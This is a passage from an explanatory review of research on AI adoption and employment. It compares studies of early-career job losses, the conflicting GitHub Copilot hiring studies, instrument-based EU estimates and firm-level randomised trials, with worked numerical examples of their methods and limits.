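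Their second argument is that over-hiring during the pandemic cannot explain the whole decline. If exposed occupations had over-hired, their employment relative to other occupations should have risen and then returned to where it started. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and then kept falling. Suppose relative employment was 100 before the pandemic, 106 at the peak and 100 again when ChatGPT came out. A correction of over-hiring would explain the fall from 106 to 100, but not a further fall to 81. The argument assumes that the pre-pandemic level was normal, which is hard to check because their longer sample starts only in 2018.

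They also point to the difference between age groups, since higher interest rates should hurt a 45-year-old programmer's employer as much as a 23-year-old's. But a company that needs to save money often cuts graduate hiring first and keeps its experienced staff, with or without AI. The pattern across types of AI use is harder to explain by interest rates, because there is no obvious reason they would do more harm to occupations where people delegate tasks to a chatbot.

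Interest rates probably account for some of the early decline but not for its continuation into 2026. This doesn't establish that AI caused the rest, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive facts, not causal estimates.

### What firm-level controls remove

Until the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put a different estimate first, one that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. It gave a relative decline of 13 percent with data to July 2025 and 16 percent with data to September. A regression of this kind has the form

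ln(young workers) = firm-by-exposure-group effect + firm-by-month effect + γ(exposure group, month) + error

The firm-by-month effect removes each firm's overall growth, as in Hampole and colleagues' comparison of occupations, and leaves only shifts between the firm's exposed and less exposed jobs. This addresses much of the concern about interest rates, because a firm that freezes all recruitment no longer affects the estimate.

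For the same reason, the regression can't show whether firms that use AI grow or shrink. For example, two firms that adopt AI might each start with 40 young workers, half of them in exposed jobs.

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Change in young workers | Estimate with firm-level controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 → 12 | 20 → 16 | −30% | −25% |
| Firm B | 20 → 24 | 20 → 32 | +40% | −25% |

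In Firm A, exposed jobs fell to 60 percent of their former number and other jobs to 80 percent, so the ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In Firm B, exposed jobs rose to 120 percent and other jobs to 160 percent, so the ratio is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The estimate is the same for both firms, although Firm A cut 12 young workers and Firm B added 16. The firm-by-month effect removes the volume of work from the accounting identity, and studies of adopters disagree mostly about whether AI raises that volume. If AI brought Firm B its new customers, the estimate would not count any of the jobs that resulted.

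Firms with only one type of job also drop out. A small software company whose young staff are all in exposed occupations lacks a less exposed group for comparison, so it adds nothing to the estimate even if it stops hiring graduates altogether.

The raw shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise avoids this limitation by adding up young workers across all firms. For July 2025, it was 15 percent, against 13 percent with firm-level controls, so most of the shortfall seems to have arisen inside firms. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different versions of the data. The raw measure doesn't separate firms that use AI from firms that don't.

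Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had also fallen in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, law and marketing. But young workers' share of staff had not fallen measurably more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. They calculated that even if every encouraging workplace had seen the largest decline consistent with their data, this would explain 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young people's share of employment, or at most about a quarter.

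The limit is looser than it sounds, because young workers made up about 8 percent of staff and a third of a percentage point is therefore about 4 percent of them. But that is less than half the 9 percent fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found in junior employment at US adopters, although the two studies define young and junior workers differently. The limit also conflicts with Bonin and colleagues' finding that young, university-educated workers had the sharpest fall at Danish adopters. The disagreement over trends applies here too.

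Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the decline in early-career jobs may be due to the economy, or to employers who stopped recruiting in anticipation of AI. If employers did stop recruiting for that reason, AI would have reduced young people's employment even at firms that had not yet adopted it, and a comparison between adopters and other firms would show no effect.

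## GitHub Copilot: more hiring in one study, less in another

Most of the studies so far define an adopter differently, which alone could explain why they disagree. Two studies of GitHub Copilot avoid this problem because both identify adopters from the licence records of GitHub, the platform where many companies store and review their code. Both also measure hiring mainly from LinkedIn profiles, one of them through Revelio Labs, yet they reach opposite conclusions. Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, found that firms with Copilot were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and that entry-level hires drove the increase. Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot reduced technical hiring, mostly of junior programmers.

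### Adopters and similar firms

In *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with Carpanelli, Amor describes the first study's design. Baird and colleagues compared about 26,000 enterprises between 2018 and 2024 using "doubly robust" difference-in-differences, which combines two models. The first estimates how likely each firm was to adopt Copilot, given its recorded characteristics, and these estimates are used to give more weight to non-adopters that resemble adopters. The second uses the same characteristics to predict how hiring would have changed without Copilot. The adjustment works if either model is right but, like matching, it can't account for plans that the researchers don't see.

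Baird and colleagues measured whether a firm hired at least one software engineer in a given month. If 50 in every 100 similar firms did, about 52 in every 100 adopters did. For entry-level engineers who don't manage anyone, the increase was 6.6 percent. New recruits at adopting firms also had about 5 percent more non-programming skills and no fewer programming skills. They take this as a sign that higher productivity and new kinds of work have outweighed any jobs lost to automation.

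They have two main arguments that adopters weren't simply firms that were already doing well. First, the increase was larger where more of the firm used Copilot, which Carpanelli told Amor was the most convincing part of the evidence. But selection could produce the same pattern, as it could among the heavy AI spenders in the Ramp data. Second, they found no sign in share prices that adopters were on better financial paths. But only listed companies have share prices, and those reflect expected profits, not plans to recruit engineers.

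The researchers are cautious about claiming causation. Baird warned that firms did not adopt Copilot at random, and Carpanelli said that early adopters tend to have more resources and be more technically mature, which accounts for part of the extra hiring.

### Contract dates set before Copilot existed

Raymond and Dillon looked for something that made some firms buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, and found it in how large companies buy software. Before programmers at such a company can use a new tool, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers must approve the supplier and agree a price, and arranging this for a single product takes time.

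These people already meet when the company's main GitHub contract comes up for review, usually once a year. That contract covers storing code and managing changes to it, and involves no AI. Even before Copilot, companies made most of their contract changes at these reviews. The share adding GitHub licences rose from about 10 to 40 percent in the two months around a review. A company whose review came soon after Copilot's launch in January 2023 could therefore buy it more easily than one whose review came a year later.

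Raymond and Dillon used the date of each firm's first review after the launch, as listed in GitHub's sales records in December 2022. They ignored later reviews because their dates could depend on whether the firm had already bought Copilot. They linked the accounts to Revelio's employment data and dropped doubtful matches, public bodies, non-profits and firms based outside the Americas and Europe. This left 5,414 firms, which they followed from January 2021 to June 2025. The average firm was 47 years old and had 8,284 employees.

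The review date serves as an instrument, as ties to universities did in the study by Babina and colleagues. Suppose 100 firms have had their review and 100 similar firms have not, and a year later 50 of the reviewed firms use Copilot, compared with 30 of the others.

| | Reviewed firms | Firms not yet reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Would have bought Copilot by now anyway | 30 | 30 |
| Buy only once they have a review | 20 (now using Copilot) | 20 (not using it) |
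| Have not bought it in either case | 50 | 50 |
| Total hires in the year | 9,400 | 10,000 |

If the review affects hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the 80 firms in the first and third rows should hire the same number of people in both groups. The 20 firms in the second row must then account for the whole shortfall of 600 hires, or 30 each. If each of them would otherwise have hired 100 people, Copilot reduced their hiring by 30 percent. Economists call these 20 firms compliers. Nobody can tell which firms they are, because a reviewed firm that buys Copilot might have bought it anyway, but only their number is needed for the calculation.

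This calculation assumes that reviews raise adoption overall and do not delay it at any firm. It also assumes that firms with early and late reviews would otherwise have followed parallel trends. To avoid using firms already affected by a review as comparisons, Raymond and Dillon used firms that had not yet been reviewed to estimate what each firm's hiring would have been without a review. Firms reviewed after 2023 served only as comparisons.

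### From contract reviews to a 29 percent fall

The first stage is the effect of a review on adoption. Six months after a review, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and after twelve months the gap was 19.3 points. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly an instrument predicts adoption, was 30.7, above the threshold of 23.1 that economists often use for a strong instrument.

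The review reduced monthly technical hiring by 7.6 percent after a year. This is the reduced-form estimate, which measures the effect of the review itself, whether or not a firm bought Copilot. Hiring began to fall about five months after the review, and the fall was statistically significant only in months eleven and twelve. Separations rose 2.9 percent, but neither that rise nor the change in headcount was distinguishable from zero.

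Raymond and Dillon divided the reduced form by the first stage to estimate the effect on compliers in log points, with both monthly and quarterly data.

| | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a review on hiring | −0.079 | −0.073 |
| Effect of a review on adoption | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Hiring effect divided by adoption effect | −0.409 | −0.340 |
| Change in technical hiring at compliers | −34% | −29% |

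The paper reports the quarterly figure first, a fall of 29 percent in technical hires, from about 55 a quarter to about 39. But the 95 percent interval runs from −0.948 to 0.088 log points, or from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent, so the estimate is not statistically significant. The quarterly effect of the review before the division is also not significant, with a standard error of 0.051. The monthly effect is significant, with a standard error of 0.038, so the evidence of a fall in total technical hiring rests mainly on the monthly data.

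In July 2026 slides, Raymond and Dillon reported a 36 percent fall among compliers, with an interval from 3 to 65 percent. Their November estimate was 29 percent. The headline figure switched from monthly to quarterly data between the two, but the monthly estimate also rose, to 34 percent. The fall looks more certain in the July result than in November's.

The division also assumes that hiring depends only on whether a firm has Copilot, not on how long it has had it. But a review brings some purchases forward. Suppose Copilot cuts hiring by 10 percent, but only after six months of use. Reviews lead 20 firms to buy it that otherwise wouldn't have it by month twelve, and lead another 10 to buy it in month two instead of month ten. By month twelve all 30 have cut their hiring because of the reviews, but the first stage counts only 20 of them, since the other 10 would have had Copilot by then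 anyway. The method therefore estimates an effect of 15 percent instead of 10. Firms that had not reached their review were buying Copilot at about 4 percent a month, so reviews probably brought many purchases forward. Raymond and Dillon state the assumption and say they can't tell a constant effect from one that builds up. The 29 percent could therefore be too high even if the reviews are a perfect instrument, but the 7.6 percent doesn't depend on this assumption.

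### Opposite signs in the same data

Raymond and Dillon also made two comparisons that researchers usually make when they lack an instrument. First, they compared hiring and headcount before and after each firm adopted Copilot, including non-adopters to remove changes common to all firms. Second, they compared firms that adopted Copilot by June 2025 with firms that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

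| Comparison | Technical hires | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Around each firm's adoption date | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Around November 2022 | −10.1% | +6.7% |

All four estimates are statistically significant. A researcher using the same firms and method would conclude that AI reduces demand for technical workers if they looked at hires, but that it raises demand if they looked at headcount.

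This can happen because eventual adopters had a hiring surge in 2021 that faded in 2022, and they kept most of the people they had hired. In an invented example where AI has no effect, an adopter starts with 100 technical workers and loses 18 a year.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 28 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Leavers | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Headcount at year end | 110 | 114 | 114 | 114 |

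Average yearly hires fall 28 percent, from 25 in 2021–22 to 18 in 2023–24, while average headcount rises 1.8 percent, from 112 to 114. Both changes come from the same burst of recruitment, which raises the baseline for hires and leaves a larger workforce. If a comparison firm hires 18 people and loses 18 every year, both changes look like effects of AI.

The ordinary estimate for hires is also fragile. In the July version, which used nearly the same firms as the November version, Raymond and Dillon found an effect of −0.002 log points around adoption dates, and 0.018 after controlling for industry and size. In November, these estimates were −0.051 and −0.029. The estimate based on contract reviews changed much less, from −0.087 to −0.079.

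Raymond and Dillon suggest that this kind of selection may help explain why firm-level studies disagree. It probably does, but the studies' results don't divide neatly by whether they measured hiring or headcount. The Danish study of firms that first used AI in 2023 found that headcount fell, while Baird and colleagues found that hiring rose.

### Testing the contract reviews

A firm's review date is a good instrument only if it is unrelated to anything else that would change the firm's hiring. Raymond and Dillon found that, before the launch, firms with reviews in the first half of 2023 were similar to the others in hiring and separation rates, recent growth, staff mix and industry, with gaps of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Eventual adopters and non-adopters differed more, by about 0.3 standard deviations in hiring rates and 0.4 in the share of software engineers.

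Size was the exception, as firms with early reviews were 0.24 standard deviations larger. GitHub's sales staff earned commission on the value of contracts, so they pursued the largest accounts early in the year, and later reviews fell in the same months. When Raymond and Dillon allowed separate trends for large, medium and small firms and for each industry, their hiring estimate changed by at most 0.008 log points. Three size groups are a crude control in a sample that includes some very large companies, but such a small change suggests that size isn't producing the result.

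They also checked whether managers bought Copilot early because a review was coming. In the months before the review, about 4 percent of the firms that did not yet have it bought it each month, with no upward trend. The rate jumped in the month of the review.

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budget meetings, where managers also set hiring targets. To test this, Raymond and Dillon moved each review date back a year, to 2022, when Copilot had no enterprise version. They found no significant change in hiring after these earlier dates. The test is limited because its data end in December 2022 and cover only two quarters after a review, while the effect they attribute to Copilot appears mainly in the third and fourth. In the second quarter, the estimate for 2022 was −0.033 log points, not far from the −0.050 they found after the launch, and neither was significant. They argue, reasonably,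 that a budget decision would start to affect hiring within two quarters, but the test would miss a budget cut that took nine months to affect recruitment.

Another test used accountants, whom almost all of the firms employ. Accountants can use general AI tools but have no use for Copilot, so a company-wide hiring freeze or the purchase of an office chatbot should affect them too. Accountant hiring was 0.035 log points higher a year after a review, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the July version the standard error was 0.043, small enough to rule out a fall as large as the one in technical hiring. This is good evidence against a company-wide freeze, but it can't rule out a cut confined to the technology department.

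### Which hires disappeared

The results for different technical jobs help assess that last possibility. Raymond and Dillon ranked eight technical roles by their share of coding work. Software engineers ranked first, at 47 percent, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality assurance engineers. Infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers had lower shares, from 19 percent down to 5 percent.

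Hiring fell in roles that were both junior and coding-heavy, and neither characteristic alone predicted the decline. Among junior staff, the estimated effect of a review was negative in all four coding-heavy roles and positive in all four others, while experienced staff showed no such pattern. The change in junior hiring relative to experienced hiring was 0.227 log points lower in the coding-heavy roles than in the others. This estimate is nearly four times its standard error, making it the most precise of the study's main findings. A general cut to the technology budget or a freeze on graduate recruitment would not obviously explain the pattern, since either should also have reduced junior hiring in systems and infrastructure work.

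Dividing by the first stage gives an estimated fall of about 40 percent in compliers' hiring of junior software engineers, with an interval from −72 to +1 percent. For experienced software engineers, the estimated fall is about 15 percent, with an interval from −56 to +64 percent. Raymond and Dillon accurately describe this as no detectable decline, but the data are also compatible with a large one. Their evidence that juniors fared worse comes more from the comparison across all eight roles than from these two estimates.

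Copilot may also have affected experienced engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, firms hired about 13 percent fewer of them from outside, while the number moved from other positions inside the firm did not change significantly. The new recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience, measured from their first degree, and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctorate. But about half of the profiles lacked the relevant education details, so these changes could partly reflect which engineers filled them in.

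Firms cut hiring of the developers who gain the most from Copilot. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, Copilot raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26 percent on average, according to MIT Sloan. The gains were 27 to 39 percent for recent hires and junior staff and 8 to 13 percent for senior staff. The accounting identity implies that the more output per junior rises, the fewer juniors a firm employs, unless it gives them more work.

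### Large firms and an early tool

These results cover the first year after a review at large, long-established companies. A start-up that can now afford to build more software might hire more programmers. Large firms may also change course, for example if they find in a few years that they have too few experienced engineers because they trained too few juniors. Compliers, by definition, waited for a convenient moment to buy Copilot, and firms that rushed to get it may have had more ambitious plans.

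Both studies end before the enterprise versions of coding agents such as Claude Code came out. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and estimated that those who adopted such agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes) than they otherwise would have.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared coding assistants and agents at 718 firms, using records of engineers' work up to March 2026. Assistants such as Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 5 percent, which was not statistically significant, and agents raised it by 23 percent. But the firms did not complete significantly more projects with either, and after they adopted agents their engineers spent longer reviewing code and sent more of it back for changes. Chen and Stratton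 found no significant change in employment. For agents, their estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9 percent in total employment and 13.8 percent in engineering employment.

That is consistent with a fall in hiring. At the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample, cutting technical hires by 29 percent for a full year would reduce technical headcount by 7 or 8 percent, well inside the limit for engineers. Chen and Stratton also compared firms by when they adopted, which firms choose. They argue that approval takes longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That may be true, but a growing firm can still start the process sooner.

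Both Copilot studies have links to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and LinkedIn. Baird and colleagues work for those two subsidiaries. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond, an economist at MIT, received a Microsoft fellowship. Microsoft would prefer the finding that Copilot customers hire more engineers, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain Raymond and Dillon's result. It could have influenced Baird and colleagues' result, though the published findings contain no evidence of this. Outside researchers would need GitHub's licence records to repeat either analysis.

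### Why the two studies disagree

| | LinkedIn and GitHub study | Contract-review study |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 26,000 | 5,414, averaging 8,284 employees |
| Period | 2018–2024 | January 2021–June 2025 |
| Workers | Software engineers | Eight technical roles |
| Outcome | Whether a firm hired anyone that month | Number of hires, when there were any |
| Comparison firms | Similar firms without Copilot | Firms still waiting for their review |
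| Whose effect | Adopters in general | Compliers |
| Result | 3 to 5 percent higher | 29 percent lower, interval −61 to +9 percent |

The difference in which workers the studies cover explains little of their disagreement. Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring of software engineers alone fell by about 27 percent at compliers, close to the figure for all technical staff, although this estimate was also imprecise.

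The difference in outcome measures probably matters most. Baird and colleagues measure whether a firm hires anyone in a given month, which would not change if a firm cut its hiring from 20 engineers a month to 14. In the other study, the typical firm made between five and six technical hires in a month when it made any. If hires arrive independently, a firm that averages 5.6 a month has a 99.6 percent chance of hiring at least one person, and after a 29 percent cut the chance is still 98 percent. A yes-or-no measure therefore mostly picks up changes at firms that hire only occasionally.

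Both studies could therefore be right. Suppose 45 of 90 small firms hire one engineer each in a typical month, and 10 large firms hire 20 each. After all 100 firms adopt Copilot, 47 small firms hire one engineer each and the large firms hire 15 each. The share of firms that hire anyone rises from 55 to 57 percent, an increase of 3.6 percent, while total hires fall from 245 to 197, a drop of 20 percent.

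Raymond and Dillon's data support this explanation. They also tested whether a review changed the chance that a firm hired any software engineers in a quarter, which is close to the other study's outcome, and found an increase of 0.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.4. Dividing by the first stage gives a range for the effect on compliers from roughly 22 points lower to 24 points higher. Baird and colleagues' increase would be about 2 to 4 points from the same starting level, which is well inside that range. The two studies therefore don't conflict on these similar outcomes, partly because the estimate from the contract reviews is so imprecise.

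Selection is the other likely cause. Firms that later adopted Copilot grew their workforce by 10.5 percent between September 2021 and September 2022, compared with 5.4 percent at firms that didn't adopt it, and some of that growth may have come from plans that no matching procedure could detect. Still, Raymond and Dillon's ordinary comparisons showed fewer hires at adopters in November and about the same number in July, so their data don't show that selection alone would produce a rise. They didn't report an ordinary comparison for the chance of hiring anyone, which would be the closest test.

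The two studies disagree most about entry-level engineers. Baird and colleagues found that adopters were more likely to hire them, while Raymond and Dillon found that adopters hired fewer. For large firms, Raymond and Dillon's evidence from contract reviews deserves more weight, because among junior jobs the fall appears only in those with the most coding, and because review dates depend less on a firm's plans than its decision to buy Copilot does. For small firms, the only direct evidence from these two studies is Baird and colleagues' comparison of adopters with similar firms. Counting the engineers that small firms hired, instead of the months in which they hired any, would show whether hiring at small and large firms really moved in opposite directions.

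## Adoption by similar firms abroad, and randomised trials

GitHub's contract reviews affected purchases of a single product. To study AI in general, Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used the share of similar American firms that had already adopted AI as their instrument. The researchers, from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, combined an investment survey with company accounts for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the US. They found that AI adoption raised output per worker at EU firms by 4 percent, mostly at medium and large firms, and raised wages, but did not change employment in the short run.

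### Borrowing the American adoption rate

According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers matched each EU firm to US firms by sector, size, investment intensity and other characteristics. They then assigned each EU firm the adoption rate of its US counterparts, whether or not the EU firm used AI itself.

Suppose a study compares two groups of European firms, A and B. Of the American firms that resemble group A, 40 percent use AI, compared with 10 percent of those that resemble group B. In Europe, 35 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B use it, a gap of 20 percentage points. If output per worker is 0.8 percent higher in group A after allowing for other differences, the estimated effect of AI on output per worker is 0.8/0.20 = 4 percent.

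The method deals well with events at individual firms. If a Spanish company wins a large contract and buys AI in the same month, the contract has no influence on how many American firms use AI, so it doesn't affect the instrument.

But dividing by 0.20 also multiplies any other difference between the groups by five. If employment in the first group is 1 percent higher for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimated effect on employment will be 5 percentage points too high. The groups could easily differ by that much, because the conditions that lead American firms to adopt AI also exist in Europe. When demand for software rises in both places, American software firms buy AI and European ones hire more people. European firms that invest heavily also tend to grow, and they are assigned the adoption rate of American firms that invest heavily.

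American data suggest that confounding by other digital technology is a serious concern. Gan found that the share of firms using AI in each US sector in 2017, years before ChatGPT, had a correlation of 0.89 with the share in 2025–26. The sectors that lead today were generally ahead when AI meant something quite different, and Gan concludes that AI adoption at sector level can't be separated from digital adoption in general. Aldasoro and colleagues matched firms on size and investment as well as sector, but both are also related to digital spending.

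Controlling for these characteristics helps only partly, because the American rate is calculated from them. If the researchers controlled for every combination of sector, size and investment, all the firms in each combination would have the same instrument, leaving no variation to compare. Using changes in the American rates over time would avoid this problem, but the study would then need parallel trends between the groups whose American peers adopted quickly and those whose peers adopted slowly.

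*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, uses a similar instrument, which multiplies each occupation's exposure to generative AI by the country's average adoption rate. The paper states that for this instrument to be valid, exposure must affect the outcome only through adoption, after controlling separately for occupation and country. The outcome is the tasks that workers say technology has removed or created, so the study doesn't add to the evidence on headcount.

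Competition could bias the employment estimate in the other direction. If American firms use AI to win customers from European rivals in the same sector, their adoption directly reduces European employment. This bias could offset the bias from shared demand, so an estimate near zero could result from two opposing errors.

If the instrument is valid, the American rate should not predict employment growth at European firms before AI was available, or more spending on technologies unrelated to AI. Testing both would help, but no checks on the instrument appear in the abstract or in the summary that the BIS published with the paper.

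### How much "unchanged" could hide

The abstract and summary also give no estimate or interval for employment, so "unchanged" is hard to interpret. The productivity result allows a rough guess of the interval. If the 4 percent gain is significant at the 5 percent level, its standard error is at most about 2 points. An employment estimate of zero with the same standard error would have an interval from −4 to +4 percent. That would rule out the 6 percent fall that Bonin and colleagues found at Danish adopters after two years. But headcount usually varies more between firms than output per worker does, so the actual interval is probably wider and may include that fall.

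The zero is also an average, so it could include losses at small firms, where Bonin and colleagues found the whole Danish shortfall. If small firms made up a quarter of the European compliers and lost 6 percent of their staff while larger ones lost nobody, the average fall would be 1.5 percent, which this method probably couldn't detect. Among the listed companies that Rice and Guerrini matched, employment growth slowed most in the middle third by assets, by 1.9 percentage points a year, and the slowdown was not statistically significant in the other two thirds. Those mid-sized companies are much larger than the Danish firms, so the effect appears at different firm sizes in the two studies.

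Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. By a common rule of thumb, 1 percent more capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of a percent, so a 4 percent gain would take about 12 percent more capital per worker. That seems a lot for AI alone. If the explanation is right, adopters were probably investing in other things too, and some of the effect would come from those investments.

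### Why trials inside one firm can't answer the question

Random assignment removes the need for an instrument, and researchers have run many randomised trials of AI at work. Most assign workers rather than firms. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), for example, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomly gave some of its customer-service chat agents an AI assistant and used the others as controls. The researchers compared the groups' service, including how often customers returned with the same problem within three days. The assistant did not significantly change that rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that these trials measure how long workers take to do a task or how good the result is.

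Measuring employment in a randomised trial within one firm wouldn't show how AI affects it. The workers with and without AI share an employer, and the number of people it needs depends on what the two groups produce together.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents and gives 500 of them an assistant that lets each handle 20 percent more chats, while the total number of chats stays the same. Over the year, 50 people leave each group. The remaining 450 assisted agents do the work of 540, so together with the 450 unassisted agents they do the work of 990. The firm therefore hires 10 people instead of the usual 100 and ends the year with 910 agents, 9 percent fewer than it would have had without the assistant. The trial shows no effect on employment, because each group lost 50 people and the 90 people the firm didn't hire belong to neither group.

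Such a trial can even give the wrong sign for AI's effect on employment. If nobody resigns and the firm dismisses its slowest agents, most of those dismissed will come from the group without the assistant. AI will then appear to protect jobs, although it caused the dismissals.

A trial that randomises workers within firms can't compare firms that have AI with firms that don't, even if it includes many employers. TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI-related changes to roles and workload* describes an experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 large firms, in which active users of a generative AI tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. Each firm had workers in both the treatment and control groups, so none was without AI.

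### A trial among 515 start-ups

A randomised trial can measure the effect of AI adoption on a firm's employment only if it randomises across firms. Raymond and Dillon consider these trials generally infeasible, and a company with 8,000 employees would probably not let a lottery decide which software it buys. Several teams have nonetheless run such trials among start-ups and small businesses.

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 high-growth start-ups in an online training programme. A computer randomly assigned them to treatment or control within groups of start-ups from the same continent, with a similar number of existing AI uses and the same early signs of success, such as revenue or a launched product. All received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for it and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone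 Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* The treated start-ups also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

The treated start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the control group, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 percent lower, and their demand for labour did not change. In the accounting identity, output per worker seems to have risen about as much as the volume of work.

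The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), defined "demand for labour" as the number of distinct sets of skills sought in the job postings that ventures expected to make, not as headcount. If the paper kept that definition, a start-up that wants one programmer and a start-up that wants five have the same demand for labour. The median team also had only four people, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, so a single hire would raise its headcount by 25 percent.

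All the start-ups in the trial also had AI. About half reported at least three uses for it before the programme began, and a yes-or-no survey would have counted nearly all the start-ups as adopters. The result therefore concerns how widely a start-up uses AI, and can't show what would have happened to employment without AI.

Still, the trial is relevant to the growth of heavy AI spenders in the Ramp data. If using more AI led start-ups to hire, the treated ventures should probably have wanted more kinds of staff, but they didn't. They also wanted less outside money, which fits the explanation that funding led the Ramp firms to buy AI rather than the reverse. This evidence is only suggestive because the trial was short and measured hiring crudely.

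### Training, tools and advice for small businesses

Other trials focus on advice or training for small businesses. In an early trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave entrepreneurs an AI adviser and found no detectable average effect on business performance (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Researchers have publicly registered plans for three more trials: Pereira-Lopez (2025), *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*, in the Czech Republic; Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, in Chile; and Aristidou (2025), *AI Adoption*, in the UK.

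| Trial | Participants | What the treated group gets | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues (Kenya) | 640 entrepreneurs | AI adviser on WhatsApp | Business performance |
| Pereira-Lopez (Czech Republic) | 168 firms | Workshops on ChatGPT and similar tools | AI use and firm performance |
| Balmaceda and Ronconi (Chile) | About 900 micro-entrepreneurs | Online course on AI and business practices | AI use, business practices, revenue, profits |
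| Aristidou (UK) | 300 to 400 firms | A year of free AI tools, with or without nine months of consulting | AI use, revenue, new products, number of employees |

Employment is a listed outcome only in the British trial. Its employee counts will come from surveys and from Companies House, the official company register. The intervention runs until the end of December 2026. All firms in the trial, including the controls, first attended workshops on adopting AI.

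Recruiting firms is difficult. An earlier London trial, "Grow with AI", attracted too few firms for a reliable statistical analysis, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority "Grow with AI" programme*. In the Czech trial, 307 firms expressed interest and 168 reached the lottery. Firms that persist are probably keener on AI than most small businesses, so the results may not apply to the rest.

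### Strong treatments and large samples

The British trial is expected to have about 200 firms in its control group and 50 in each treatment group. Suppose yearly employment growth varies between small firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is modest given that one hire enlarges a ten-person firm by 10 percent. The standard error for one treatment group is then 20 × √(1/50 + 1/200) = 3.2 points, and the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 9 points or more.

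That is the effect of offering the tools, and some control firms will buy AI anyway. If the offer raises the share of firms using AI by 30 percentage points, AI would have to change employment by about 30 percent at the firms that use it because of the offer for the trial to detect the effect reliably. If the true effect at those firms were a 6 percent fall, the trial would have a 9 percent chance of detecting it.

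Researchers can use larger samples when the treatment is only a piece of information. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) worked with Italy's central bank to tell half of a sample of firms how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robots. Most had underestimated the number. The information made firms more likely to plan to adopt robots but had no significant effect on AI adoption. The trial's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), allows for up to 5,000 firms and includes a plan to link them to employment records.

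With 2,500 firms in each half and the same standard deviation, such a trial could detect a change in employment of about 1.6 percent. But if the information raised AI use by 3 percentage points, the trial could detect AI's effect only if AI changed employment by more than 50 percent at the firms the information persuaded to use it. Any change in employment could also come from the robots. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers had not checked whether firms carried out their plans.

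Two similar experiments share the weakness of a mild treatment. *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann, 2025) describes one at the European Central Bank that measures about 5,000 firms' beliefs about competitors and intentions to invest in AI. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024) outlines a planned experiment with 6,000 German firms, with labour demand among the outcomes. Some firms would hear about studies of AI's productivity benefits and others about adoption in their own industry.

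A trial whose treatment raises AI use by 30 points would need about 3,900 firms, roughly ten times as many as the British one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6 percent effect. It would also need to run long enough for the effect to appear. At the Copilot customers, the fall in hiring became statistically significant only eleven months after a review, whereas the Chilean trial gives its control group the course after six months. But in a longer trial, more of the control firms will start using AI, so the difference in use between the groups will shrink while any effect on headcount is still building up.

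## From single firms to total employment

Even a trial large enough to measure AI's effect on adopters wouldn't show its effect on total employment, because adoption at one firm can change employment at others. Suppose an adopter grows from 100 workers to 110, partly by winning customers from a rival that shrinks from 100 to 88. Difference-in-differences would estimate that AI raised the adopter's employment growth by 10 − (−12) = 22 percentage points, even though the two firms' combined employment fell by 1 percent, from 200 to 198.

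Business stealing violates the assumption that adopters don't affect the comparison firms. Comparing the adopter with a similar firm in a distant market would fix only half of the problem. If that firm stayed at 100 workers, the estimate would be 10 percent, which is correct for the adopter but misses the 12 jobs lost at the rival. A lottery wouldn't help either, because the winners could still take the losers' customers.

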